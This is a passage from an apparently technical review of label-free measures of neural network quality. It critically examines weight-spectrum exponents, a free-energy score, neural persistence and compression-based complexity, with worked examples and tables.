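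Their remedy is to cut every weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same proportions, pool the eigenvalues of the blocks and fit alpha to the result. They tested it mostly on decisions that depend on alpha. For example, an existing pruning method uses alpha to decide what share of each layer's weights to set to zero. When 70% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-13B were removed, starting with the smallest, using the corrected alpha reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2,029 to 414, which still means a severely damaged model. When a better pruning method removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, the corrected alpha reduced perplexity from 96 to 79.

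These results suggest that the correction makes alpha more comparable between layers. They don't test whether the correction would let alpha rank whole models of different architectures.

### Alpha during grokking and after it

Prakash and Martin followed alpha through a grokking run that lasted much longer than usual. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse "anti-grokking". The table gives alpha for the first two weight matrices at three points in the run:

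| Layer | 100,000 steps (before grokking) | 1 million steps (peak accuracy) | 10 million steps (after the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Alpha was lower at each successive point, even though test accuracy rose and then fell, so it can signal the collapse only with a threshold at 2. The run fits that threshold poorly, since the average alpha was 2.9 at peak accuracy, about as far above 2 as it was below 2 after the collapse. The value of 0.9 is also well outside the range in which the fit is reliable. The simple formula for alpha cannot produce a number below 1, so this value presumably comes from a fit that also cuts off the power law at the largest eigenvalue.

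*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), a longer version of the study, made alpha a secondary signal. The earlier version reported that alpha dropped below 2 before and during the fall in accuracy. The longer version places the drop just after the fall, which makes alpha much less useful as a warning.

Their new main signal is the correlation trap. WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and recomputes the spectrum, which should then follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. An eigenvalue far above the upper edge is a trap. Neither layer had any traps before the collapse. Afterwards, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the first layer ended with two traps and the second with one, but test accuracy declined only slightly, so a trap does not always mean a severe loss of accuracy.

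The second experiment contradicts a simple rule about alpha. Prakash and Martin trained a small transformer on modular addition until it, too, grokked and collapsed. Alpha was near 2 at the peak, as the theory predicts, but then rose, reaching 3.1 in one layer, which is inside the supposedly healthy range. They attribute the increase to traps that distort the fit, and say one has to look at the spectra as well as alpha.

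Prakash and Martin write that an alpha near 2 often accompanies the best performance, but "it is not guaranteed", and some very well-trained models have layers with an alpha far above 2. Two production language models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, have unusually many layers with an alpha below 2. They suggest that this may hurt the models in unpredictable ways, but an unusual alpha isn't evidence of a fault without a separate test of performance.

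The MNIST result is also open to Chou and colleagues' objection to inflated initial weights, since these were eight times their usual size.

### Reading a spectrum too early

A value from a single checkpoint can mislead even when the measure is sound. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) studied the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a smooth count of its significant singular values, in networks that learned modular arithmetic. The effective rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after test accuracy had risen. At the moment of grokking, it was three to five times its final value in small fully connected networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in a transformer. Stable rank showed the same temporary peak.

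The error can hide differences between networks. Truong compared two runs that differed only in how large the weights could become. At grokking, their effective ranks were about 46 and 48. With further training, one stayed near 42 and the other fell to about 12, so a comparison made only at grokking would have missed the effect of limiting the weights.

The delay depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a component that rescales the signal inside the network, 87% of the compression had happened by the time of grokking. When Truong added layer normalisation and changed nothing else, the figure dropped to 25%. Training for longer does not fully solve the problem, because in some runs the rank levelled off and then fell again.

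These results concern ranks, but alpha was also still falling in the MNIST run when accuracy peaked. A single value of alpha from a downloaded checkpoint doesn't show whether alpha had settled.

### What SETOL derives and what it assumes

For years, the special role of $\alpha = 2$ was an observation without a derivation. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive it in *SETOL* (semi-empirical theory of learning). The theory uses statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the typical behaviour of systems with very many parts. In its basic model, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Martin and Hinrichs define a layer's quality as its contribution to the agreement between the two networks on new inputs, and they express this quality as a function of the layer's measured spectrum.

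The theory adds to the earlier work formal reasons for using alpha and AlphaHat, a prediction that correlation traps harm generalisation, and a second test of an ideal layer. This test, the ERG condition, is named after a method in physics for simplifying a system step by step while preserving its large-scale behaviour. In a small three-layer network and in large public models, layers with alpha near 2 also came close to meeting the ERG condition.

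The derivation relies on two standard approximations from physics, the annealed and the high-temperature approximation, and treats the network one layer at a time. It also makes two further simplifying assumptions, including the ERG condition. Getting from a spectrum to a quality score also requires a mathematical model of the spectrum, which Martin and Hinrichs choose partly by heuristics. They call the theory "semi-empirical" because it combines derivation with assumptions justified by data.

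Alpha and the ERG condition are computed from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement, though encouraging, is not independent evidence about test accuracy. In the theory, an alpha of 2 is the boundary between generalisation and overfitting. But during the collapse on modular addition, the fitted alpha rose from 2, so it need not fall below 2 when a network stops generalising.

### Which measures survive rescaling

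To apply the rescaling test, suppose the first layer has four units, each connected to one input, and its eigenvalues are again 1, 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$, with the usual compensation in its outgoing weights, multiplies its eigenvalue by $c^2$. The table shows what happens to the first layer's measures when the cutoff for alpha is the smallest eigenvalue:

| Change to incoming weights | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Alpha | AlphaHat term |
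|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 1.96 | 1.77 |
| All four units times 10 | 38.7 | 28.3 | 1.88 | 1.96 | 5.70 |
| Largest unit times 10 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 4.23 |
| Largest unit halved | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.44 | 1.47 |

Like stable rank, alpha is unchanged by rescaling a whole layer but not by rescaling a single unit. Halving one unit's incoming weights, in a rescaling that leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, moves alpha from the supposedly overfitted side of 2 to the healthy side.

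AlphaHat can fail for the whole network even when the scaling is uniform within each layer. Suppose one layer has an alpha of 2 and the next has an alpha of 4. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 adds 2 to the first layer's logarithm and subtracts 2 from the second's. AlphaHat changes by $(2 \times 2 - 4 \times 2)/2 = -2$, an apparent improvement, while the average log spectral norm stays the same.

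Ordinary training can produce some of these differences. Many networks normalise the signal after a layer, which cancels any uniform scaling of that layer's weights. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can give such a network the same function at every step while one makes the weights far larger. Any measure of weight size then grows while test error stays the same. Stable rank and alpha would avoid this particular problem if all the weights in each matrix grew by the same factor.

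Transformer weights can be changed even more freely without affecting the output. An attention head multiplies each token by a value matrix $V$, averages the results and multiplies the average by an output matrix $O$. Replacing $V$ with $AV$ and $O$ with $OA^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$, provided any bias added after $V$ is also multiplied by $A$. If the rows of $V$ are linearly independent, some $A$ makes all the nonzero singular values of the new value matrix equal 1. The new matrix then has no heavy tail and the highest possible stable rank, but the model's predictions are the same.

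## A free energy computed from final-layer weights

Alpha and AlphaHat came from patterns observed in weight spectra. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a score from a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics. The score needs only the weights of the final layer, and it ranks many fully trained image classifiers well. But its closest match to test loss during training depends on a setting taken from the test results.

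### Marginal likelihood and free energy

In a network with a linear final layer, the earlier layers turn each input into a list of features, and the final weight matrix $W$ turns the features into outputs. For $n$ training inputs, with $d$ features and $m$ outputs per input, the features form an $n \times d$ matrix $\Phi$, $W$ is a $d \times m$ matrix, and the outputs are $\Phi W$. The labels form an $n \times m$ matrix $Y$.

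The marginal likelihood measures how well the features suit the labels, averaged over final layers drawn at random:

$$Z(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_W\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\lVert \Phi W - Y \rVert_F^2 / \tau\right)\right]$$

The entries of $W$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero, called the prior. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily errors count. The free energy is $-\log Z$, so lower is better. If there were only three possible final layers, all equally likely, with squared errors of 0, 1 and 4, then at $\tau = 1$ the marginal likelihood $Z$ would be $(1 + 0.37 + 0.02)/3 \approx 0.46$ and the free energy would be 0.77.

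Features can have a high free energy for two reasons. Fitting the labels may require very large final-layer weights, which are unlikely under the prior. Or the features may be so large that random final-layer weights spread the outputs widely, so few land near the labels.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) showed in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that, in an idealised model of training, the trained features concentrate where the marginal likelihood is high.

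### How the features and labels drop out

The definition uses both the features and the labels. To remove them, Wilson and colleagues assume that the final layer $W$ fits every training label exactly, so $\Phi W = Y$, and has the smallest norm of any matrix that does.

The simplest case has one training example with label $y$, one feature $\varphi$ and one weight $w$. If the prior gives $w$ a variance of $1/s$, the output $\varphi w$ is normal with variance $\varphi^2/s$. As the temperature goes to zero, the free energy becomes minus the log of the probability density at $y$, apart from a constant:

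$$\frac{s\,y^2}{2\varphi^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi\varphi^2}{s}$$

An exact fit means that $\varphi = y/w$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{s\,w^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\log w^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{s} + \frac{1}{2}\log y^2$$

The feature no longer appears, and the label appears only in the last term. That term is the same for every network trained on this example, so it cancels when you compare two networks. With a label of 6 and $s = 1$, the other three terms add up to 4.32 for a network with feature 2 and weight 3, and to 1.42 for one with feature 6 and weight 1.

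The general case works the same way, with $W^\top W$ in place of $w^2$ and $Y^\top Y$ in place of $y^2$. After dropping the shared terms and averaging over the outputs, Wilson and colleagues arrive at

$$F = \frac{s}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^\top W) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{s}$$

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. Enlarging the weights raises the first term and lowers the second. The scale parameter $s$ sets the balance between the two terms.

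The derivation makes strong assumptions. It requires the features to have only as many independent directions as there are outputs, even if the last hidden layer has thousands of units. Classifiers can come close to this late in training, when the features of all images in a class become nearly identical. The derivation also assumes squared error and an exact fit to the training data, but classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, and many large language models never fit their training data exactly.

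Language models usually have more outputs than features, which makes the determinant of $W^\top W$ zero. In that case, Wilson and colleagues use $WW^\top$, but the derivation supports that version only for comparing models with the same number of features and the same training data. It therefore doesn't cover comparing models from companies that trained on different text.

### The score at its self-chosen scale

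One way to set $s$ is to choose the value that minimises $F$, which is one divided by the mean eigenvalue. The formula then reduces to

$$F = \frac{1 + \log 2\pi}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

The first part is a constant, about 1.42. The second part depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Added to the constant |
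|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 16, 1 | 8.5 | 4 | 0.38 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the score, but rescaling a single unit does. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. A rescaling that halves the first hidden unit's outgoing weights makes both eigenvalues 1, which lowers the score to its minimum even though the network still computes the same function.

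### A model of heavy-tailed spectra

The score is lowest for a flat spectrum, which has no heavy tail. This seems to contradict the idea that good models tend to have heavy-tailed spectra. To relate the score to heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues use the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed as a model of the spectra of trained networks.

The model is built on eigenvalue repulsion. The probability of a set of $N$ eigenvalues includes the factor

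$$\prod_{i<j} |\lambda_i - \lambda_j|^{\kappa/N}$$

which is small when two eigenvalues are close together. With two eigenvalues, halving the gap between them multiplies the factor by 0.5 if $\kappa = 2$ but only by 0.93 if $\kappa = 0.2$. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law of random matrices. A small $\kappa$ gives a heavy tail, in the form of a power law with an exponential cutoff.

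Hodgkinson and colleagues attribute weak repulsion to structure in the matrix. In a symmetric matrix with no structure, the eigenvectors point in random directions and every pair of eigenvalues repels. In a diagonal matrix with independent entries, the eigenvectors are fixed and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so they don't repel. Training that makes the eigenvectors less random could therefore produce a heavy-tailed spectrum without any heavy-tailed individual weights. Correlations in the data can add to the tail, but different architectures trained on the same data have different tail exponents, which suggests that these correlations aren't the only cause.

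Like Martin and Mahoney, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a small AlexNet with different batch sizes and found heavier tails with smaller batches. The fitted $\kappa$ was 5.5 for batches of 100, 1.9 for batches of 50 and nearly zero for batches of 5, but with batches of 5 the network no longer learned the task well. They call it "premature" to link $\kappa$ precisely to generalisation.

### What "optimal heaviness" means

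Wilson and colleagues define heaviness as $h = \kappa/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the rate of the exponential cutoff. They prove that if the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, then for any fixed $\kappa$ the free energy of a large layer has a single minimum, at

$$h^* = \frac{2\gamma}{s}$$

where $\gamma$ is the layer's ratio of columns to rows. But they also show that the mean eigenvalue in this model is $\kappa/(2\gamma\beta)$, so $h$ is just the mean eigenvalue times $2\gamma$. The optimal heaviness is reached when the mean eigenvalue equals $1/s$. It is a condition on the size of the weights, not on the shape of the tail.

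The shape depends on $\kappa$, and once $h$ is at its optimum, the free energy falls as $\kappa$ rises. Their formulas for the mean and the second moment imply that

$$\frac{\text{variance of the eigenvalues}}{(\text{mean eigenvalue})^2} = \gamma + \frac{2\gamma}{\kappa}$$

For $\gamma = 0.5$, this ratio is 1.5 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.6 at $\kappa = 10$. For a given mean, a larger $\kappa$ therefore gives a more even spectrum, which agrees with the formula based on the two means. Hodgkinson and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that better models should have a smaller $\kappa$.

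The Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, which is the spectrum of an untrained layer, has the lowest free energy. Wilson and colleagues reply that an untrained network generally does not fit a complex dataset, so the comparison should include only networks that do. Among those, the free energy is lowest for the spectrum closest to Marchenko-Pastur. On this account, a heavy tail looks more like a by-product of fitting the data than a cause of good generalisation.

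As with absolute deviation and the Jacobian norm, a low score is therefore a good sign only if the network has fitted its training data, and checking that requires labels.

### Ranking finished models

The main test used image classifiers from torchvision, a public library of trained models, with the weights available in May 2026. Wilson and colleagues computed each measure's rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet. Lower values of the first three measures, and usually of alpha, are supposed to mean better models, so a negative correlation supports the measure.

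| Models | Free energy | Frobenius norm | AlphaHat | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights, without the two groups below | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Dropout just before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Older weights for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 |

The correlation of −0.71 is good for a score that uses one matrix per model, but it excludes two large groups of models on which the score failed. For VGG, which uses dropout, the score ranked the models mostly backwards, with a correlation of 0.81. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final weights, and that splitting a vision transformer at its last layer may be too crude, but they did not test either explanation. Someone with only the weights would need to know how the model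 was trained before trusting its score.

The table also weakens the earlier evidence for norms and AlphaHat. The Frobenius norm, which ranked the older ResNets perfectly, correlates in the wrong direction on the current ones (0.50). The free energy ranked both sets of ResNets well (−0.90 and −1.00).

There is much less evidence from language models. Wilson and colleagues compared six Pythia models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and found a correlation of −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, it was −0.77. With only six models, correlations at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. Larger models in a family usually do better, so parameter count might rank them just as well, but the study does not include that comparison.

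### Following a training run

Wilson and colleagues also tracked the score during training, in ResNet50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in Pythia 1B and 12B. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional layer, because the final layer has only ten eigenvalues. They report correlations between the score and test loss of 0.927 and 0.984 for the image classifiers, and 0.986 and 0.965 for the language models.

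These figures depend on how the researchers set $s$. They used one divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test loss, and kept this value for the whole run. When they recomputed $s$ at every epoch, the correlation for the image classifiers was very poor.

Rearranging the formula shows why. Let $r$ be the mean eigenvalue at some epoch divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test loss. Then

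$$F = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}(r - 1 - \log r) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}}$$

The middle term is zero when $r = 1$ and positive otherwise. It therefore reaches its minimum at the epoch with the lowest test loss, whatever the weights are. Suppose the mean eigenvalue halves from each checkpoint to the next:

| Checkpoint | Mean eigenvalue | Middle term if checkpoint 2 has the lowest test loss | Middle term if checkpoint 3 does |
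|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The same four sets of weights produce a minimum at either checkpoint, depending on the test results.

This term probably accounts for most of the change in the image classifiers' scores. In the fitted model, $\kappa$ stayed roughly constant while $\beta$ rose and the smallest eigenvalue fell in proportion. The whole spectrum therefore shrank without changing shape, so the ratio of the two means hardly changed. Wilson and colleagues also report that test loss was lowest when $h$ reached its optimal value, but this follows from the way they set $s$.

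The result is not completely circular, because a high correlation over the whole run also requires the test loss to fall and rise at roughly the same pace as the middle term. But the method can't find the best epoch of a run in progress, and Wilson and colleagues list the need to tune $s$ afterwards as a limitation.

For the language models, recomputing $s$ at every checkpoint also worked, so the score could be computed without test results. But the test loss mostly fell during these runs, so a steady drift in the score could have produced the same correlation.

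The choice of layer also matters. In the ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, every layer's score correlated above 0.9 with model quality, but each layer used its own $s$, taken from the best epoch. In Pythia 12B, the scores for most of the matrices that produce attention's queries and keys correlated strongly in the wrong direction.

### What a label-free test would need

A fair test would fix $s$ and the choice of layer before anyone looked at the test loss. This may be possible because the best $s$ in the ResNet50 was nearly constant among convolutional layers of the same type and roughly doubled from one type to the next, so a rule based on the architecture might predict it. Researchers could work out such a rule on some training runs and apply it unchanged to others, including runs where the test loss rises again. They would then need labels only to check the predictions. They should also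 compare the score with simpler predictors, such as the epoch number and the mean eigenvalue.

Loftus (2026) ran this kind of test on alpha in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*. Loftus trained small MNIST networks with 21 levels of label noise and predicted the accuracy at each level from a line fitted to the other 20. Alpha in one middle layer explained 98% of the variation, while the best norm explained 15%. Loftus then kept the labels correct and trained networks with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. Alpha explained only 17% of the variation in these networks, while the overall size of the weights explained 22%. A test of the free energy would have to vary both the data and these settings, because a measure that predicts accuracy when one changes may not predict it when the other does.

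## Topology and compressibility of the weights

Spectral measures treat a weight matrix as a map that stretches vectors. Topological measures treat it as a graph of strong and weak connections, and compression measures treat it as a file to compress. These last two kinds need only the parameters, and in early results both track the progress of training. Simpler statistics of the weights seem to explain a good part of those results.

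### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, turn each layer into a graph. The layer's input and output units are the nodes, and each weight is an edge between an input and an output. The calculation uses persistent homology, a method from topology for finding features that last over a wide range of scales:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest one in the whole network.
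2. Start with no edges, so that every unit is a separate component.
3. Add the edges from the largest weight down. Whenever an edge joins two components, record 1 minus its scaled weight.
4. Take the square root of the sum of the squared records.

Suppose a layer has inputs $a$ and $b$, outputs $c$ and $d$, and weights of 4, −3, 2 and 1, where 4 is the largest weight in the network:

| Edge | Scaled weight | Effect | Record |
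|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$c$ | 1 | Joins $a$ and $c$ | 0 |
| $b$–$d$ | 0.75 | Joins $b$ and $d$ | 0.25 |
| $a$–$d$ | 0.5 | Joins the two pairs | 0.5 |
| $b$–$c$ | 0.25 | None, since $b$ and $c$ are already connected | None |

The neural persistence is $\sqrt{0^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.56$. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$, the maximum for three merges, gives 0.32. A network's value is the average over its layers. A layer scores 0 if all its weights equal the largest one. The layer in this example would score 0.82 if one weight were large and the other three were zero.

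Rieck and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 650 units each on MNIST, repeating each training recipe 50 times. Batch normalisation raised neural persistence and dropout raised it more, in line with their effects on test accuracy.

They also used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. The usual rule stops when the loss on a held-back validation set has not improved for a set number of epochs, which uses up labelled examples. Their rule stops when neural persistence has not risen for that many epochs. On FashionMNIST, averaged over 625 combinations of settings, it stopped about half an epoch earlier than the usual rule and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. When they shuffled most of the training and validation labels, the usual rule stopped late or never and the network overfitted, while the new rule stayed stable.

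The rule was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where training sometimes ran up to 15 epochs longer than under the usual rule, out of a maximum of 80. Rieck and colleagues suspect that the rule fails when an architecture cannot learn the task, which is hard to know without labels. It also reduced accuracy by up to 4% when applied to a convolutional layer.

Neural persistence also can't rank trained networks by accuracy. Rieck and colleagues trained small networks from initial weights chosen to give a high value. Among the networks whose final neural persistence was between 0.9 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from about 10% to 86%. The stopping rule relies only on the value levelling off, which is a much weaker requirement than following test loss.

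### Why it mostly follows the variance

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, found that neural persistence in deep networks is roughly a proxy for the variance of the scaled weights. As edges are added from strongest to weakest, each unit first joins another through its strongest connection, so neural persistence mostly reflects the strength of these connections. If large weights are scattered at random, the typical strength of a unit's strongest connection depends on the overall distribution of weights, not on which units they connect. In trained networks, when the variance is smaller, each unit's strongest connection tends to be weaker, and neural persistence is therefore higher.

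The arrangement of the weights can affect neural persistence when large weights are concentrated on a few units. In a layer with two inputs, three outputs, four weights of 1 and two of 0, the neural persistence before normalisation is 0 if the four large weights connect all five units. If both of one output's weights are 0, the value is 1 because that output joins last.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether real networks have such concentrations by shuffling the weights within each layer, as WeightWatcher does to find correlation traps. The networks had two to four weight matrices and were trained on three datasets of small images. Shuffling made a statistically detectable difference in 60 of the 72 first layers and in none of the 144 later ones. Among networks with the same architecture and training data, the logarithm of the variance accounted for 93% to 99.9% of the variation in neural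 persistence.

The variance also worked about as well as neural persistence in practice. As a stopping rule, it ended training one to two epochs later, with almost the same accuracy. It separated the dropout, batch normalisation and plain networks equally well on MNIST, but neither measure separated them on FashionMNIST. Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with the original code and advice from its developers. They suspect that differences in the training settings were the reason.

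### Paths through the whole network

Averaging over layers ignores how strong connections in one layer line up with those in the next. Girrbach and colleagues' alternative, deep graph persistence, builds a single graph between the network's inputs and its final outputs. They first standardise each layer by subtracting its mean weight and dividing by its standard deviation, then take absolute values and scale them as before. A path is as strong as its weakest edge, and the edge between an input and an output gets the strength of the best path between them:

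$$S_{ab} = \max_{\text{paths } a \to b}\ \min_{\text{edges on the path}} |w|$$

If one path has weights 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.6, their strengths are 0.2 and 0.5, so $S_{ab} = 0.5$. The rest of the calculation is neural persistence applied to the matrix $S$.

The new measure no longer follows the variance, but it was no better for early stopping. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the parameters alone are enough to assess generalisation.

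The method did better at detecting corrupted images. Here it multiplies each weight by the activation entering it, so the result depends on the input, and compares the result with averages from 1,000 labelled training images. On batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, it detected the corruption 51% of the time, compared with 31% for an earlier method based on neural persistence and 19% for the network's output probabilities. It was weaker on subtle changes such as rotation. The application is useful, but it needs inputs and labels and gives little information about how complex the network's function is.

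### Weights as the output of a short program

Compression measures are based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object. A program can print a million zeros with a short loop, but to print a million random bits it has to contain nearly the whole list. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers estimate it.

The block decomposition method estimates it for a matrix of zeros and ones by cutting the matrix into small blocks, usually 4 by 4. A table gives the complexity of each block. Researchers built the table by running enormous numbers of tiny programs and counting how often each block came out, on the principle that simple objects are the output of many programs. A block that makes up one in 1,024 outputs has a complexity of $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The total is

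$$C = \sum_{\text{distinct blocks } r} \big(K(r) + \log_2 n_r\big)$$

where $K(r)$ is the table value and $n_r$ is the number of times the block appears. If a matrix contains a 10-bit block three times and a 14-bit block once, the total is $10 + 1.6 + 14 = 25.6$ bits. Four different 14-bit blocks would give 56.

Block entropy is a simpler alternative that uses only the frequencies of the blocks. Any two blocks with frequencies 3/4 and 1/4 give an entropy of 0.81 bits, whatever they contain.

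### The control with random data

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, applied both measures to networks that compute with only the signs of their weights, so turning the weights into zeros and ones loses nothing. They trained five sizes of network on shrunken MNIST images, 200 times each, and correlated each measure with the training loss over epochs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for three sizes and for a control experiment:

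| Hidden units | Data | Block decomposition | Block entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | MNIST | 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| 32 and 16 | MNIST | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| 128 and 64 | MNIST | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| 32 and 16 | Random inputs and labels | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.80 |

On MNIST, complexity fell along with the loss, and block decomposition tracked the loss more closely than entropy did. This advantage shrank in larger networks, where the same blocks recur so often that their counts make up most of the complexity estimate.

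The control used random labels on random inputs, so there was no general rule to learn. Both measures still fell with the training loss, and entropy correlated with it at least as well as block decomposition. A correlation with training loss is therefore evidence that the weights become more regular as the fit improves, but not that they encode a pattern that holds for new data.

Sakabe and colleagues instead infer that block decomposition's advantage comes from structure in the data, because it loses that advantage when there is no structure to learn. This inference is plausible but indirect, since it depends on a difference between two correlations at one network size. The control also replaced early stopping with a fixed 15 epochs and changed the inputs as well as the labels.

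The control network also may not have memorised much. It had 3,872 one-bit weights, apart from its normalisation parameters. If each run used 25,000 examples, as on MNIST, storing their labels would take about 83,000 bits. The loss may therefore have fallen only slightly, and a slow drift in both quantities is enough to produce a high correlation.

A more direct test would be to train networks on the same images, some with correct labels and others with shuffled labels, and compare their complexity at equal training loss. If learned structure simplifies the weights, the networks trained on correct labels should have lower complexity.

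### Compressing full-precision weights

Ordinary networks store each weight as a number with many digits, so keeping only the signs discards most of that information. Block decomposition also saturates in large networks. There are 65,536 possible 4-by-4 blocks of signs, and about 2.4 million random signs contain 90% of them. Beyond that, the estimate grows mainly through the counts of how often each block occurs.

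In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues extend the method to such weights and call the result QuBD. They quantise each weight, usually to one of 256 levels, and write the level as eight binary digits. Each digit position forms a matrix of zeros and ones, called a bit-plane. With four digits, for example, levels 5 and 12 are 0101 and 1100, so the top plane contains 0 and 1 and the next contains 1 and 1. QuBD applies block decomposition to each plane and adds the results. To compare networks, they divide each network's total by the value for random weights, so a score of 100% means the weights are no simpler than random ones.

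In all four fully connected networks tested, which had 0.6 to 13.7 million parameters, test accuracy rose and QuBD complexity fell as the amount of FashionMNIST training data grew. The size of the fall is unclear. The paper's text puts the largest network's complexity at about 5% of its initial value, but the tables list values of 90% to 97%, which could be either the complexity that remains or the reduction.

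Neither gzip, a common file compressor, nor block decomposition of the signs showed a meaningful relationship with learning in these networks. But in this comparison, gzip was run on the raw weights, whose last digits look random. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues ran gzip on the quantised bit-planes, the trends were easier to see. Some of QuBD's advantage may therefore come from quantising the weights and separating the digits rather than from the table of tiny programs.

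The result also depends on a very small share of the weights. Before quantising, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues clip the most extreme 0.1% of weights in each layer. Across 100 public image models, the median complexity of the top bit-plane was 89% of the random value with this clipping, 78% when they clipped only 0.01%, and 35% without clipping. One extreme weight can move the middle of the range away from zero, so nearly all the other weights get the same top bit. Like neural persistence, QuBD partly reflects how far the largest weights lie from the rest.

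The arrangement of the weights also affects their complexity, at least in convolutional layers. Rearranging ResNet-18's weights so that weights from the same small filter were no longer adjacent raised the complexity of a bit-plane by up to 12.5 percentage points. Shuffling the weights in every layer, as Girrbach and colleagues did, would show how much of the total reduction in complexity comes from arrangement.

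The limited evidence on whether QuBD follows test loss is mixed. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, complexity fell and then rose as the network began to overfit. In a small network that learned addition modulo 97, complexity stayed high while the validation loss was high, fell when that loss reached zero after about 1,000 epochs, and kept falling afterwards. In the Pythia language models, however, the complexity of the top bit-plane stayed nearly flat while the loss fell, and it dropped only after the loss had levelled off.

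The overfitting run also makes it less clear that complexity can distinguish memorising from learning. Complexity rose when this network began to overfit, but it fell in Sakabe and colleagues' control, where there was nothing to learn except individual examples. The two experiments used very different networks, so we cannot yet identify memorisation by whether complexity rises or falls.

A more practical use of QuBD is choosing how many bits to keep per weight when shrinking a model. In five ImageNet classifiers quantised to 16 bits, only about the top five bit-planes were noticeably simpler than random, and the models kept most of their accuracy with 4 to 6 bits per weight.

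### The function or one way of writing it

All of these measures can change when the weights change but the function does not. The table applies reordering and the rescaling symmetry to the hidden units of a ReLU network:

| Measure | Reorder units | Rescale a whole layer | Rescale one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural persistence | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Deep graph persistence | Same | Same | Changes |
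| Block decomposition or entropy of the signs | Changes | Same | Same |
| QuBD | Changes | Same | Changes |
| gzip on raw weights | Changes | Changes | Changes |

In the two-by-two example, halving unit $c$'s incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights lowers the layer's neural persistence from 0.56 to 0.47, if no other weight in the network exceeds 3. Sign-based measures pass both rescaling tests, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. They fail when the units are reordered, because reordering changes which weights share a block.

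If a network's weights have a short description, so does the function it computes, because a fixed program can read the weights and run the network. The converse is false. A network with random hidden weights and a final layer of zeros outputs zero for every input, even though its hidden weights barely compress.

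## Measures taken before training

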